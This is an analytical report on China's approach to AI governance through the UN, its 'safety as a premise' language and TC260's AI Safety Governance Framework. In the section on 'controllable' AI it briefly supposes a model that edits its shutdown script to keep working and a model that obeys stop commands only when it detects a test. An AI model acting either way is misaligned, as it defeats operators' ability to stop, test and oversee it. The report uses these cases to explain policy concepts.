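# China's position on AI governance through the United Nations and on safety as a condition of AI development

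## Who speaks for China on AI, and what the United Nations does about it

The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" through which countries agree on rules for artificial intelligence (AI). It also holds that AI should develop only if it stays safe and under human control (the Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure"). Officials often state the two positions together. In September 2026, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about American technology leaders who wanted AI development to slow down. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China takes AI's risks seriously, works to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and supports the UN as the main channel, according to *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

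A spokesperson's answer carries less weight than many of the other texts in which China's government sets out its views. To judge what China has committed to, a reader needs to know who issued a text and whom it binds.

### The Party, the Premier and the diplomats

China's Communist Party directs the government, including its cabinet and ministries. In the guide *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes that the Party holds the real political power and exercises it through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. Ministries and agencies write almost all the AI regulations. The leaders above them give direction and approval but seldom deal with the details.

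Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, is the most senior person who speaks for China on AI, but he rarely discusses it at length. On 25 April 2025, the Politburo, the Party's leading group of officials, held a study session on AI. Xinhua (2025) reported that Xi called there for self-reliance, a focus on applications, and AI development that is beneficial, safe and fair. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, counted the published summary of the session among "precious few utterances" on AI directly from Xi.

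Xi (2026) gave a fuller statement, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He made four points, on openness, security, cultural diversity and global governance. Five weeks later Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, addressed a meeting in Xi'an that the UN's deputy secretary-general attended. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) used Xi's four headings word for word and cited Xi under each. Guo's answer in September also repeated a phrase from Xi's speech, "inherent and secondary risks".

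Not all of the diplomats' language came from Xi's speech. In the official English text, Xi asked countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations", which is weaker than calling it the "main channel". Sun and Guo used "main channel" after the speech, and China's ambassador in Geneva had used it eleven days before. Xi's text does include the demand that AI stay "always under human control". On this evidence, Xi backs the safety claim more directly than the "main channel" claim, but a difference of wording in one speech is weak evidence that he and the ministry disagree.

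Premier Li Qiang ranks below Xi and heads the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council's best-known AI documents, the national development plans of 2017 and 2025, are about building the technology and spreading it through the economy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency under the State Council, coordinates AI policy between ministries. The leadership never announced that role, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how well.

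The Foreign Ministry conducts China's AI diplomacy and has assigned the work to its Department of Arms Control. The ministry lists disarmament, non-proliferation and export control among the department's other concerns and names Sun as the department's director-general. Sun already had the title of coordinator for AI affairs in October 2025, according to a ministry news item, *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025).

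Ambassadors present the ministry's position at the UN. Fu Cong, who heads the permanent mission in New York, said on 31 July 2026 that China would use the UN's "broad platform" to consult other countries on major questions of AI governance (China Daily, 2026). The mission also organises meetings. In May 2026, Fu and Zambia's ambassador chaired a meeting of a group of countries interested in AI capacity-building (helping countries gain the skills, computing power and data to use and develop AI). More than 120 representatives attended, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Jia Guide represents China at the UN in Geneva, where another ambassador, Shen Jian, handles disarmament.

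### The regulator and its standards committee

Most of China's binding AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. The CAC is both a state agency and a Party office. It is also called the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and both names appear together in the English translation of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now.

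For years the CAC focused mainly on politically sensitive content, and it designed its compulsory registration and testing of AI models with that focus in mind. Sheehan finds that over roughly the last two years it has also paid attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It has little experience discussing such technical questions with foreign officials, so the people who decide what "safe" means in Chinese regulation mostly don't explain China's position abroad.

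TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, sits under the CAC. It drafts technical standards and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide that classifies AI risks and recommends measures against them. For the third version, released on 14 September 2026, TC260 brought in research institutes and companies and worked under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

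### How much each kind of text weighs

The order below is approximate because a speech by Xi can influence every ministry even though it has no legal force, while a technical regulation that binds every AI company may reveal nothing about foreign policy.

1. Laws and ratified treaties. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws that bind companies, citizens and state agencies. China has no general AI law. In March 2026 the Standing Committee planned only to "strengthen research" on one, as reported in China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Two months later the State Council put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Meanwhile the CAC and other agencies regulate one technology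 at a time through administrative measures, a pattern that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes. These rank below laws, but companies must obey them too.

2. Speeches by the top leader. They set the vocabulary and the priorities, and officials then cite them as authority.

3. Initiatives and action plans. The government addresses these to other countries. The main one is the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and its verbs are "call on", "suggest" and "oppose". It obliges nobody, China included. It carries weight because Xi proposed it personally and because officials present later documents as ways of carrying it out. TC260 did so with the first version of its Framework, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes.

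4. Technical guidance. The Framework is not binding. But Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it leads to rules that are. Four months after the first version TC260 had a draft plan of the standards needed to apply it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. They judge that the Framework speaks mainly to Chinese regulators and developers, which in their view makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts really think about the risks.

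5. Spokespersons' answers. These are official and on the record, but short, and they respond to whatever a journalist happens to ask. They are most useful for seeing how the ministry fits a standing formula to a new event. On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked Guo whether new AI talks with the United States meant that China's stance had shifted. Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was willing to talk to Washington as well, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

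6. Articles by scholars. These do not state the government's position at all, even when the state employs the author.

Foreign readers often meet Chinese views on AI through such articles, which can look official because of where they appear. *An AI cooperation blueprint for the Global South* (Wang, 2026), an article on Chinese–Arab cooperation, appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, and a Fudan University institute that does policy research for the Foreign Ministry reposted it. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) presents the views of Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Dai Xin, of Peking University's law school. Both institutions belong to the state, as do most Chinese universities, but working at one gives a scholar no power to commit the government to anything. Publication in a state newspaper shows that the editors found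 an argument acceptable, not that a ministry has adopted it. Legal scholars have also written complete draft AI laws, which Legal 500 notes have no legal effect.

Some scholars do advise the government, so the distinction between scholars and officials is not always clear. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together existing institutes and well-connected experts, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, but says its exact relationship to the state is unclear. Sheehan heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, though it is not formally part of the government. He also observes that the Chinese experts best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and that those with power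 often have little experience of such talks or little desire for them.

### What the UN bodies can do

No single UN agency is responsible for AI. Several bodies deal with it, and their powers differ a great deal.

The General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote. It can pass resolutions, create new bodies and ask the Secretary-General for work, but its resolutions on AI do not bind governments. A government that backs the General Assembly as the main channel for AI therefore takes on no legal duty by doing so. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the results of AI diplomacy generally as soft law, or commitments without legal force. Companies and civil society groups take part in many of the forums for this diplomacy, but states still control the agenda, the negotiation and the follow-up.

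The Security Council deals with threats to international peace and security, and the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out its decisions. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) hold permanent seats and can each veto a resolution. Either China or the United States could therefore block a binding measure on AI.

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva, does more technical work. Governments and companies use it to agree on standards, which are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. The agency also hosts a yearly summit called AI for Good.

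In 2025 the UN General Assembly added two bodies that deal only with AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Member states had agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets out the details. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to its record.

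The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so a Chinese or American member does not represent Beijing or Washington. The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The Panel's main task is a yearly report that assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The resolution requires this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. The resolution does not give them the power to inspect AI companies or test their models.

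The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) also reports the Panel's central difficulty, which is that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

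The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting, lasting at most two days, where governments join companies, researchers and civil society groups to compare approaches and hear the Panel's report. They also discuss subjects including safe AI systems, human rights, open-source software and the needs of developing countries. Its members launched it in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*. The first full session opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Jia called there for the UN to remain the main channel and for a focus on capacity-building, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

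The Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary of each session, but the Dialogue does not negotiate treaties. After the second session, due in New York in 2027, the co-chairs are also to consult governments and look for "common understandings" on priorities, which is the closest the resolution comes to rule-making. Those understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form. Until then, both depend on existing UN staff and budgets, plus voluntary contributions.

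The resolution excludes military AI from the work of both bodies. Diplomats discuss it in separate UN meetings. Shen set out China's views at one such set of informal exchanges in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

### The main Chinese texts, 2023 to 2026

The dates of diplomatic documents up to September 2025 follow the list in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, a page that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs keeps under its Department of Arms Control.

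- July 2023: Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, binding rules from the CAC and other agencies
- 20 October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative, the basic statement of principles
- 1 July 2024: General Assembly resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, a UN text that China promoted
- 4 July 2024: Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance
- 9 September 2024: AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, from TC260
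- 27 September 2024: AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All
- 21 April 2025: paper for the UN on military AI and international security
- 25 April 2025: Xi's remarks to the Politburo study session on AI
- 26 July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan, a thirteen-point programme
- 15 September 2025: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0
- 24 September 2025: AI+ International Cooperation Initiative
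- 17 July 2026: Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai
- 14 September 2026: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0
- 6 November 2026: ratification of the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, which Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports

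## Safety as a condition of development

No Chinese official appears to have said verbatim that AI should develop "on the premise of ensuring safety". A search of official texts found no use of the two obvious Chinese versions, 在确保安全的前提下 and 以安全为前提, about AI. The search was not exhaustive, so the phrase may well exist in some speech. For now, the claim that AI may develop only if it is safe (the "safety premise") has to rest on other wordings, some of which support it much better than others.

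### The premise clause

The nearest wording is in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The official English version says countries should develop AI "on the premise of ensuring social security" and of respecting humanity's rights and interests. "Social security" is an unfortunate translation, since in English it usually means pensions and benefits. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, uses 社会安全, which means the safety or security of society.

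The grammar of the clause suggests a condition. It uses the construction 以…为前提 ("taking … as the premise"), and *qianti* (前提) can mean "precondition". Someone who read only this clause could reasonably conclude that safety comes before development.

But the ministry doesn't say how safe AI must be, who checks, or what happens if a country goes ahead anyway. The clause concerns society as a whole, so a model that gave its users bad medical advice might be unsafe for them without breaching it. Elsewhere, the Initiative gives all countries an equal right to develop and use AI, without making that right depend on safety. In the introduction, the ministry also asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security", which is hard to reconcile with ranking one strictly above the other.

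Xi used the word *qianti* ("premise") loosely in November 2013, when he said that national security and social stability are the *qianti* of reform and development, and that reform can keep advancing only if the country has both. Lanzhou University's *兰州大学校院两级党组织理论学习中心组学习参考* (2025), a collection of Xi's remarks for Party study groups, reprints the passage. Xi was presenting a programme of deeper reform and arguing that China needed a national security commission to go with it. He wasn't proposing to delay reform until the country was secure. This is a single example and doesn't concern AI, but it shows that a "premise" in Party language can be something the state maintains while development goes on.

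The clause is still current. China (2025) submitted the Initiative's text again that November, to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development.

### Brakes, accelerators and wings

Senior officials have mostly explained the relation between safety and development through comparisons. The one that sounds most like a precondition came from the foreign minister, Wang Yi, at a press conference on 7 March 2024. *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024) reports him as saying that "brakes should be checked before setting off". The comparison suggests that safety checks should come before development, and that development should not go ahead if they fail.

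Wang's other remarks weaken this interpretation. Wang had just described AI as being in a stage of explosive growth, so development was already under way. Wang also called for equal emphasis on development and security and for embracing new opportunities. The practical steps were to keep AI under human control, to make systems easier to interpret and predict, and to plan for assessing and controlling risks. Wang didn't suggest holding back any model until those steps were complete.

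Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang also talked about brakes at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, but his point was that good brakes let the driver go faster. Cao (2025), in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, quotes him as saying that without control over the brakes "we can't confidently press the accelerator". Ding was answering a question from the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, and went on to warn that disorderly competition in AI could turn into a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Cao sums up Ding's view as a need to balance safety with progress.

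Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry made the most categorical statement, in Xi'an on 21 August 2026: "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development." This could be a rule that nobody may develop AI until it is secure, or a prediction that insecurity will eventually wreck development. The prediction fits better with Sun's previous sentence, which compared development and security to the two wings of a bird, each reinforcing the other. A bird needs both wings to fly, so the comparison suggests that development would fail without security, rather than that it should be forbidden.

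Chinese diplomats were prioritizing safety even before the Initiative. An archive's summary of *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023) lists priority for safety and human control among the ambassador's recommendations to the Security Council in July 2023, along with equal access to AI for developing countries and the use of AI for sustainable development. Giving safety priority is a weaker position than making it a condition of development.

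### Equal emphasis on development and security

Officials repeatedly use the phrase 发展和安全并重, "equal emphasis on development and security". It appears in the Initiative, in Wang's and Sun's remarks and in the ministry spokesperson's answers, and China's UN ambassador Fu Cong used it again at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Nobody using the phrase has explained how to give equal weight to, for example, a percentage point of economic growth and a small chance of a disaster.

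The idea is older than China's diplomacy on AI. In *理论视野下的安全与发展*, an essay on how security and development relate in theory, Jie Dalei (节), who teaches international relations at Peking University, cites the Party Central Committee's recommendations of 29 October 2020 for the 14th Five-Year Plan. They made "coordinating development and security" part of the guiding thinking for the whole economy. Jie distinguishes several ways the two can relate. In the simplest, each strengthens the other and is the other's premise (*qianti*). If the relation is mutual, calling security the premise of development doesn't settle which should give way when they conflict, because development is equally the premise of security.

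Some officials admit that development and security can conflict. When Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, he said that the question of "how to find a balance between development and security" urgently needed more consensus across society, according to a news-agency story carried by SpaceDaily. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) paraphrases Li as warning that development must be weighed against security risks.

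Yao (姚, 2025), a scholar at Fudan University, explains the phrase in the same way. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, Yao calls China's way of balancing innovation and governance "equal emphasis".

China's paper on military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, submitted to the UN in 2025, takes much the same position. It says that countries should minimise risk and take the necessary steps to reduce it, but that these steps should not hinder technical innovation or peaceful use. If safety were a strict condition, countries would have to take the necessary steps even when they hindered innovation.

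By contrast, one saying holds that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). Its origin is unclear, and none of the officials quoted above used it about AI. Xi made a similar remark at an Asian security summit in Shanghai in May 2014, saying that for most Asian countries development is the greatest security. He was talking about regional peace, so quoting the saying as China's policy on AI extends it a long way.

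### One word for safety and security

Both "safety" and "security" in these statements translate *anquan* (安全), which covers safety (the absence of accidents or harm) and security (protection from threats, including threats to the state). Translators into English have to choose one word, and official translators have chosen differently within a single text.

The spokesperson Guo Jiakun's answer of 15 September 2026 is a good example. In the Chinese report by Shao and Wu (邵 and 吴, 2026), *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义*, Guo uses *anquan* throughout. Xinhua's English version has "security" in some places and "safe" or "safety" in others:

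- equal emphasis on development and "security"
- the bottom line of "security"
- AI that is "safe", reliable and controllable
- the AI "Safety" Governance Framework

In Chinese there is no division between *security* and *safety*. Someone reading only the English might wrongly conclude that China weighs security against development and has a separate safety policy for making AI work properly.

Translators also disagree about how to translate *anquan*, which can mean either "security" or "safety". In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi asked what happens to *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), translates this as a question about how to ensure "security". Another translation, Xi (2026), *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence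 Governance*, edited by the newsletter Sinocism, makes it a question about how to guarantee "safety". "Security" brings to mind hackers and hostile states, while "safety" brings to mind a faulty medical system. The official summary later uses "safe, secure and controllable", perhaps to cover both meanings.

The ambiguity matters because *anquan* can also refer to the security of the political system. In May 2025 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on national security. The bilingual edition, *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), opens by calling security "of paramount importance to any country". The Chinese edition, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), has headings about putting political security first, protecting the Party's hold on government, and keeping emerging fields "safe and reliable" (安全可靠).

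Officials who call for safe AI aren't always thinking of the Party's rule. When Guo talks about preventing loss of control, the meaning is clearly technical. But a Chinese regulator could apply the safety premise both to a model that helps people make weapons and to one that writes forbidden political commentary. This is a real possibility, given the regulator's long focus on political content. A foreign government that agrees with China that "AI must be safe" may therefore be agreeing to more or less than it thinks.

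In the official summary of the Shanghai speech, Xi asks countries to strengthen the "line of security" around AI and then to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". He supports *anquan* when it means preventing abuse and keeping AI under human control but objects when one country invokes it at the expense of others, and he doesn't say how to tell the two apart.

The words around *anquan* usually show which meaning is intended. Next to "reliable" or "controllable", it tends to be about how a system behaves, and next to "national" or "political", it is about the state. Its meaning is broadest when it is paired with "development", which is one reason the phrase about equal emphasis is hard to interpret precisely.

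### Three ways to read the safety premise

Suppose that all sides agreed on what "safe" means. They could still disagree about what it means for safety to come first. The official wordings leave room for three views:

- **Safety as a condition.** A developer has to meet a safety standard before going ahead. If the system doesn't meet it, no benefit is large enough to make up for that.
- **Safety in a balance.** The government compares the expected benefits with the expected harms and allows the system if the benefits are larger.
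- **Development as a source of security.** The government compares benefits and harms in the same way, but also counts the danger of falling behind. A country without advanced AI might be poorer, depend on foreign suppliers or be easier to attack.

A hypothetical example shows how much these differ. A company wants to release a model that would bring 100 units of benefit but has a 2% risk of causing an accident that does 3,000 units of harm. The expected loss is 2% of 3,000, or 60 units.

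A government that treats safety as a condition and caps the risk of such an accident at 1% forbids the release, whether the model is worth 10 or 100. A government that strikes a balance allows it, because 100 is more than 60.

If the risk is 4%, the expected loss rises to 120, so the balancing government says no as well. But a government that counts falling behind as a loss of 50 units compares 150 with 120 and still says yes. The table gives the results for four levels of risk.

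| Risk of the accident | Expected loss | Condition: risk of 1% at most | Balance: benefit of 100 | Development as security: 100 plus 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15 | Release | Release | Release |
| 2% | 60 | No release | Release | Release |
| 4% | 120 | No release | No release | Release |
| 6% | 180 | No release | No release | No release |

The balancing government would accept a risk of up to about 3.3%, and the one that worries about falling behind would accept up to 5%. The 5% figure depends heavily on the 50 units of harm assigned to falling behind, which is much harder to estimate than the harm from an accident. If officials put the harm of falling behind at 200 units, they would accept a risk of up to 10%. The main weakness of treating development as security is that a government frightened enough of its rivals can justify almost any risk.

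A condition isn't always the strictest approach. A model with a 0.5% risk of an accident that would do 25,000 units of damage passes the 1% ceiling, but the balancing government forbids it because the expected loss is 125 units. A ceiling on probability protects people from very large disasters only if it falls as the possible damage grows.

The two approaches also differ in who has to prove what. Developers can't put a single figure on such risks. Suppose the company can say only that the risk is between 0.5% and 3.5%. A government that balances risks against benefits might use the midpoint of 2% and allow the release. A government that requires proof of a risk below 1% would ask for better evidence first, even though the true risk might be below 1%. For a technology that people understand poorly, this difference could matter more than the exact ceiling.

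### Which reading fits the official texts

What officials have said fits a balance best, with a minimum level of safety underneath it that they have never defined.

Officials at every level constantly use the language of balance, which supports reading China's position as a balance between development and safety. Li spoke of finding a balance, and the white paper on national security has a section on a "dynamic balance" between development and security. Even the Initiative, which contains the premise clause, puts equal emphasis on both. In an answer on 15 September, Guo said that as AI develops faster, it becomes more important to calibrate regulation and to strengthen safeguards promptly. This also fits a balance, because it describes safeguards keeping up with development, whereas under a condition development would wait for them.

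Part of the case for a minimum is that Guo, in the same answer, said China holds to the "bottom line" of security. In Chinese political language a bottom line (底线) is a limit that nobody may cross, rather than the final result, as it often is in English. Xi's demand in Shanghai that AI be "always under human control" also sets a limit, since "always" allows no exceptions, even when the benefits are large. Sun's two wings fit this reading too, because a bird can't make up for a missing wing by growing the other one bigger. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies goes further in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech. In Arcesati's view human control is a precondition for everything else the Party wants from AI, although "control" can mean several things, including political control.

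There is some support, though less, for the view that development is itself a source of security. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports Fu telling the Security Council that exclusive technological "small circles" hold back development and also create serious hidden dangers for global security, because standards split and systems stop working together. One of the white paper's headings pairs strengthening security through development with pursuing development in security. The argument that China must accept a dangerous system because it might otherwise fall behind does not appear in these texts. Officials are unlikely to make that argument in speeches to foreign audiences, so its absence is weak evidence of what they tell each other.

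On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Guo replied two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and called for the joint development of AI, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. An official who believed that safety must come before development could easily have welcomed the proposed slowdown instead, at least in principle.

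This is only moderate evidence against the strict reading. Guo may have distrusted the people making the proposal, who run the main competitors of China's AI companies. Guo's answer the next day was softer and mentioned the need to stop AI from getting out of control. Guo did not say in either answer what China would do about a system that nobody could show to be safe.

At the Security Council on 23 September, Altman said that companies shouldn't build AI systems without strong evidence that they can align them (make them act as people intend), monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This is a real condition on development because it specifies who has to act, what they have to show and what happens if they can't. Shang and Tan (尚 and 谭, 2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that the French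 foreign minister wanted AI's capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Fu called for equal emphasis on development and security, and in Xinhua's accounts of the speech he neither asked for a pause nor ruled one out.

Some people in China do want safety to come first in the strict sense. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences tells a commentator from the Party newspaper People's Daily why safety should be the top priority for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The article's headline continues "Better slow than sorry", though China Daily notes that the views aren't necessarily its own.

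The official position may be moving toward Zeng's. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's collection that safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' speeches on AI, often as a brief mention, and that Xi gave it a prominent place in July 2026. Lu connects the change to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier, and isn't sure that action will follow. A firmer commitment would need a numerical limit on risk, or at least a test. Taken literally, "always under human control" allows no risk of losing control, and no developer can prove that the risk is zero. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and no Chinese official has publicly said who that is or where the limit lies.

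## What Chinese officials mean by safe and controllable AI

Xi's demand that AI stay "always under human control" sets a limit only if people know what counts as control. Officials rarely explain this when they list "controllable" alongside "safe" and "reliable." The AI Safety Governance Framework, written by the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, is much more specific because it goes through the risks one at a time.

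### What has to be kept safe, and from what

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats this promise and extends it to risks to the survival and development of humanity.

TC260's opening statement of principles has changed in the same direction. In 2024 it included a line about safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests. The 2026 statement omits that line and includes a commitment to study shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. National security is still on the list of things to protect, but the list now also covers a danger that every country would face together.

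In version 3.0, TC260 discusses defects in the models, attackers who tamper with them, people who misuse them, foreign governments that cut off supplies, slow changes to society and culture, and AI systems that act against instructions. The word *anquan* covers protection from all of these dangers. The principle doesn't set an order of priority among the four protected interests for cases where they conflict, such as when monitoring users for national security invades their privacy.

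### What "controllable" can mean

In DigiChina's collection of comments on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati writes that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The word also has a technical meaning, that a person can direct and stop a system.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had this technical meaning in mind when he told the Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns that AI could cause human extinction. The memo collects encouraging statements, so it is a better guide to what Chinese officials have said than to how often they say it.

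In version 3.0, TC260 breaks the technical meaning down further. It says that unexpected behaviour by AI models makes three things harder:

- directing a system while it works
- interrupting it
- testing its safety in a way that gives valid results

Testing belongs on this list because a model might obey a stop command only when it detects a test. Its operators would then wrongly believe they could stop it.

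"Controllable" can also mean that the state governs what AI systems produce and how people use them. In version 1.0, TC260 listed threats to "ideological security" among the risks from AI-generated content. In version 3.0, it warned that attackers could bypass models' guardrails and make them produce illegal information, which in China includes some political commentary. State control in this sense can require limiting users' control, because the model is supposed to refuse forbidden questions.

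Finally, controllable AI means having control over supply. In both versions TC260 warns that certain countries use export restrictions and other coercive measures to disrupt the global AI supply chain. In 2024 it thought they might cut off chips, software and tools, and by 2026 it had added services. Its remedy in version 1.0 was to develop chips, frameworks and software jointly and to diversify suppliers, which is different from buying only Chinese products. The aim was to prevent any single foreign government from stopping China's AI industry.

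An AI system can be controllable in some of these senses but not in others. Suppose that a Chinese company trains a model on Chinese chips, and the model refuses every question that the censors want it to refuse. When an engineer orders it to shut down halfway through a long task, it edits the shutdown script and keeps working. This model would satisfy the censors and the officials who worry about foreign suppliers, but the engineer could not control it.

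Suppose the company switches to an American model, which it uses over the internet. This model stops as soon as the engineer tells it to, but it discusses forbidden subjects freely, and its owner or the American government could withdraw it at any time. A regulator who tested only for content and supply would approve the Chinese model and reject the American one, although the American one is safer in the sense that matters most for preventing accidents.

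Open models raise a similar problem. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone can then use to run the model) helps secure supply, because no foreign government can take the model away from its users. But TC260 writes in version 3.0 that people can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that a developer can't repair every copy. Users can switch off only their own copies, so nobody can shut down the model everywhere. TC260 also criticizes closed models, because one company sets the safety rules, outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them.

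Xi encouraged open source in the Shanghai speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, takes this to mean that China isn't ready to abandon open models despite the safety concerns. Schaefer adds that the models' popularity gives China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. If that happened, those countries would face some of the same dependence that TC260 wants China to avoid.

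### Inherent, application and secondary risks

Version 3.0 divides AI risks into three classes. Inherent risks (内生) come from technical defects or weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the environment they run in. Application risks come from misuse, abuse and malicious use. Secondary risks (衍生, which TC260's English text also translates as "derivative") are effects on social structures, the natural environment, culture and ethics. They also include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

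A medical chatbot could pose all three kinds of risk. If it invents a dangerous dose, the risk is inherent. If a criminal uses it to find out how to poison someone, the risk comes from its application. If hospitals rely on it so heavily that young doctors never learn to diagnose patients, the risk is secondary.

The 2024 version of TC260's safety framework (version 1.0) divided risks into two classes, inherent risks and application risks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, writes in the China Daily article *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 2.0 added secondary risks, such as challenges to employment and ethics. Version 1.0 had already mentioned changing attitudes to employment and the disruption of the social order, but listed them as ethical risks of applying AI rather than in a separate class.

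Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks by severity, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Wen sees a shift in version 3.0 towards agents and embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world).

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
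| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, secondary | Inherent, application, secondary |
| Loss of control | Last item under ethical risks | A guiding principle | A guiding principle, plus entries under several classes of risk |
| Measures | Registration of powerful systems, traceability, emergency plans | Grading of risks, principles for trustworthy AI | Measures matched to the grade of risk, supervised trials, a framework for managing agents |

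TC260 sorts risks into classes inconsistently. It counts an interruption of chip supplies as an inherent risk, although an export ban isn't a defect in the AI itself. It puts agents under application risks, although some of the problems it lists, such as misunderstanding what a user wants, come from the limits of the agent's own reasoning. The individual entries are therefore a better guide to TC260's concerns than the class names.

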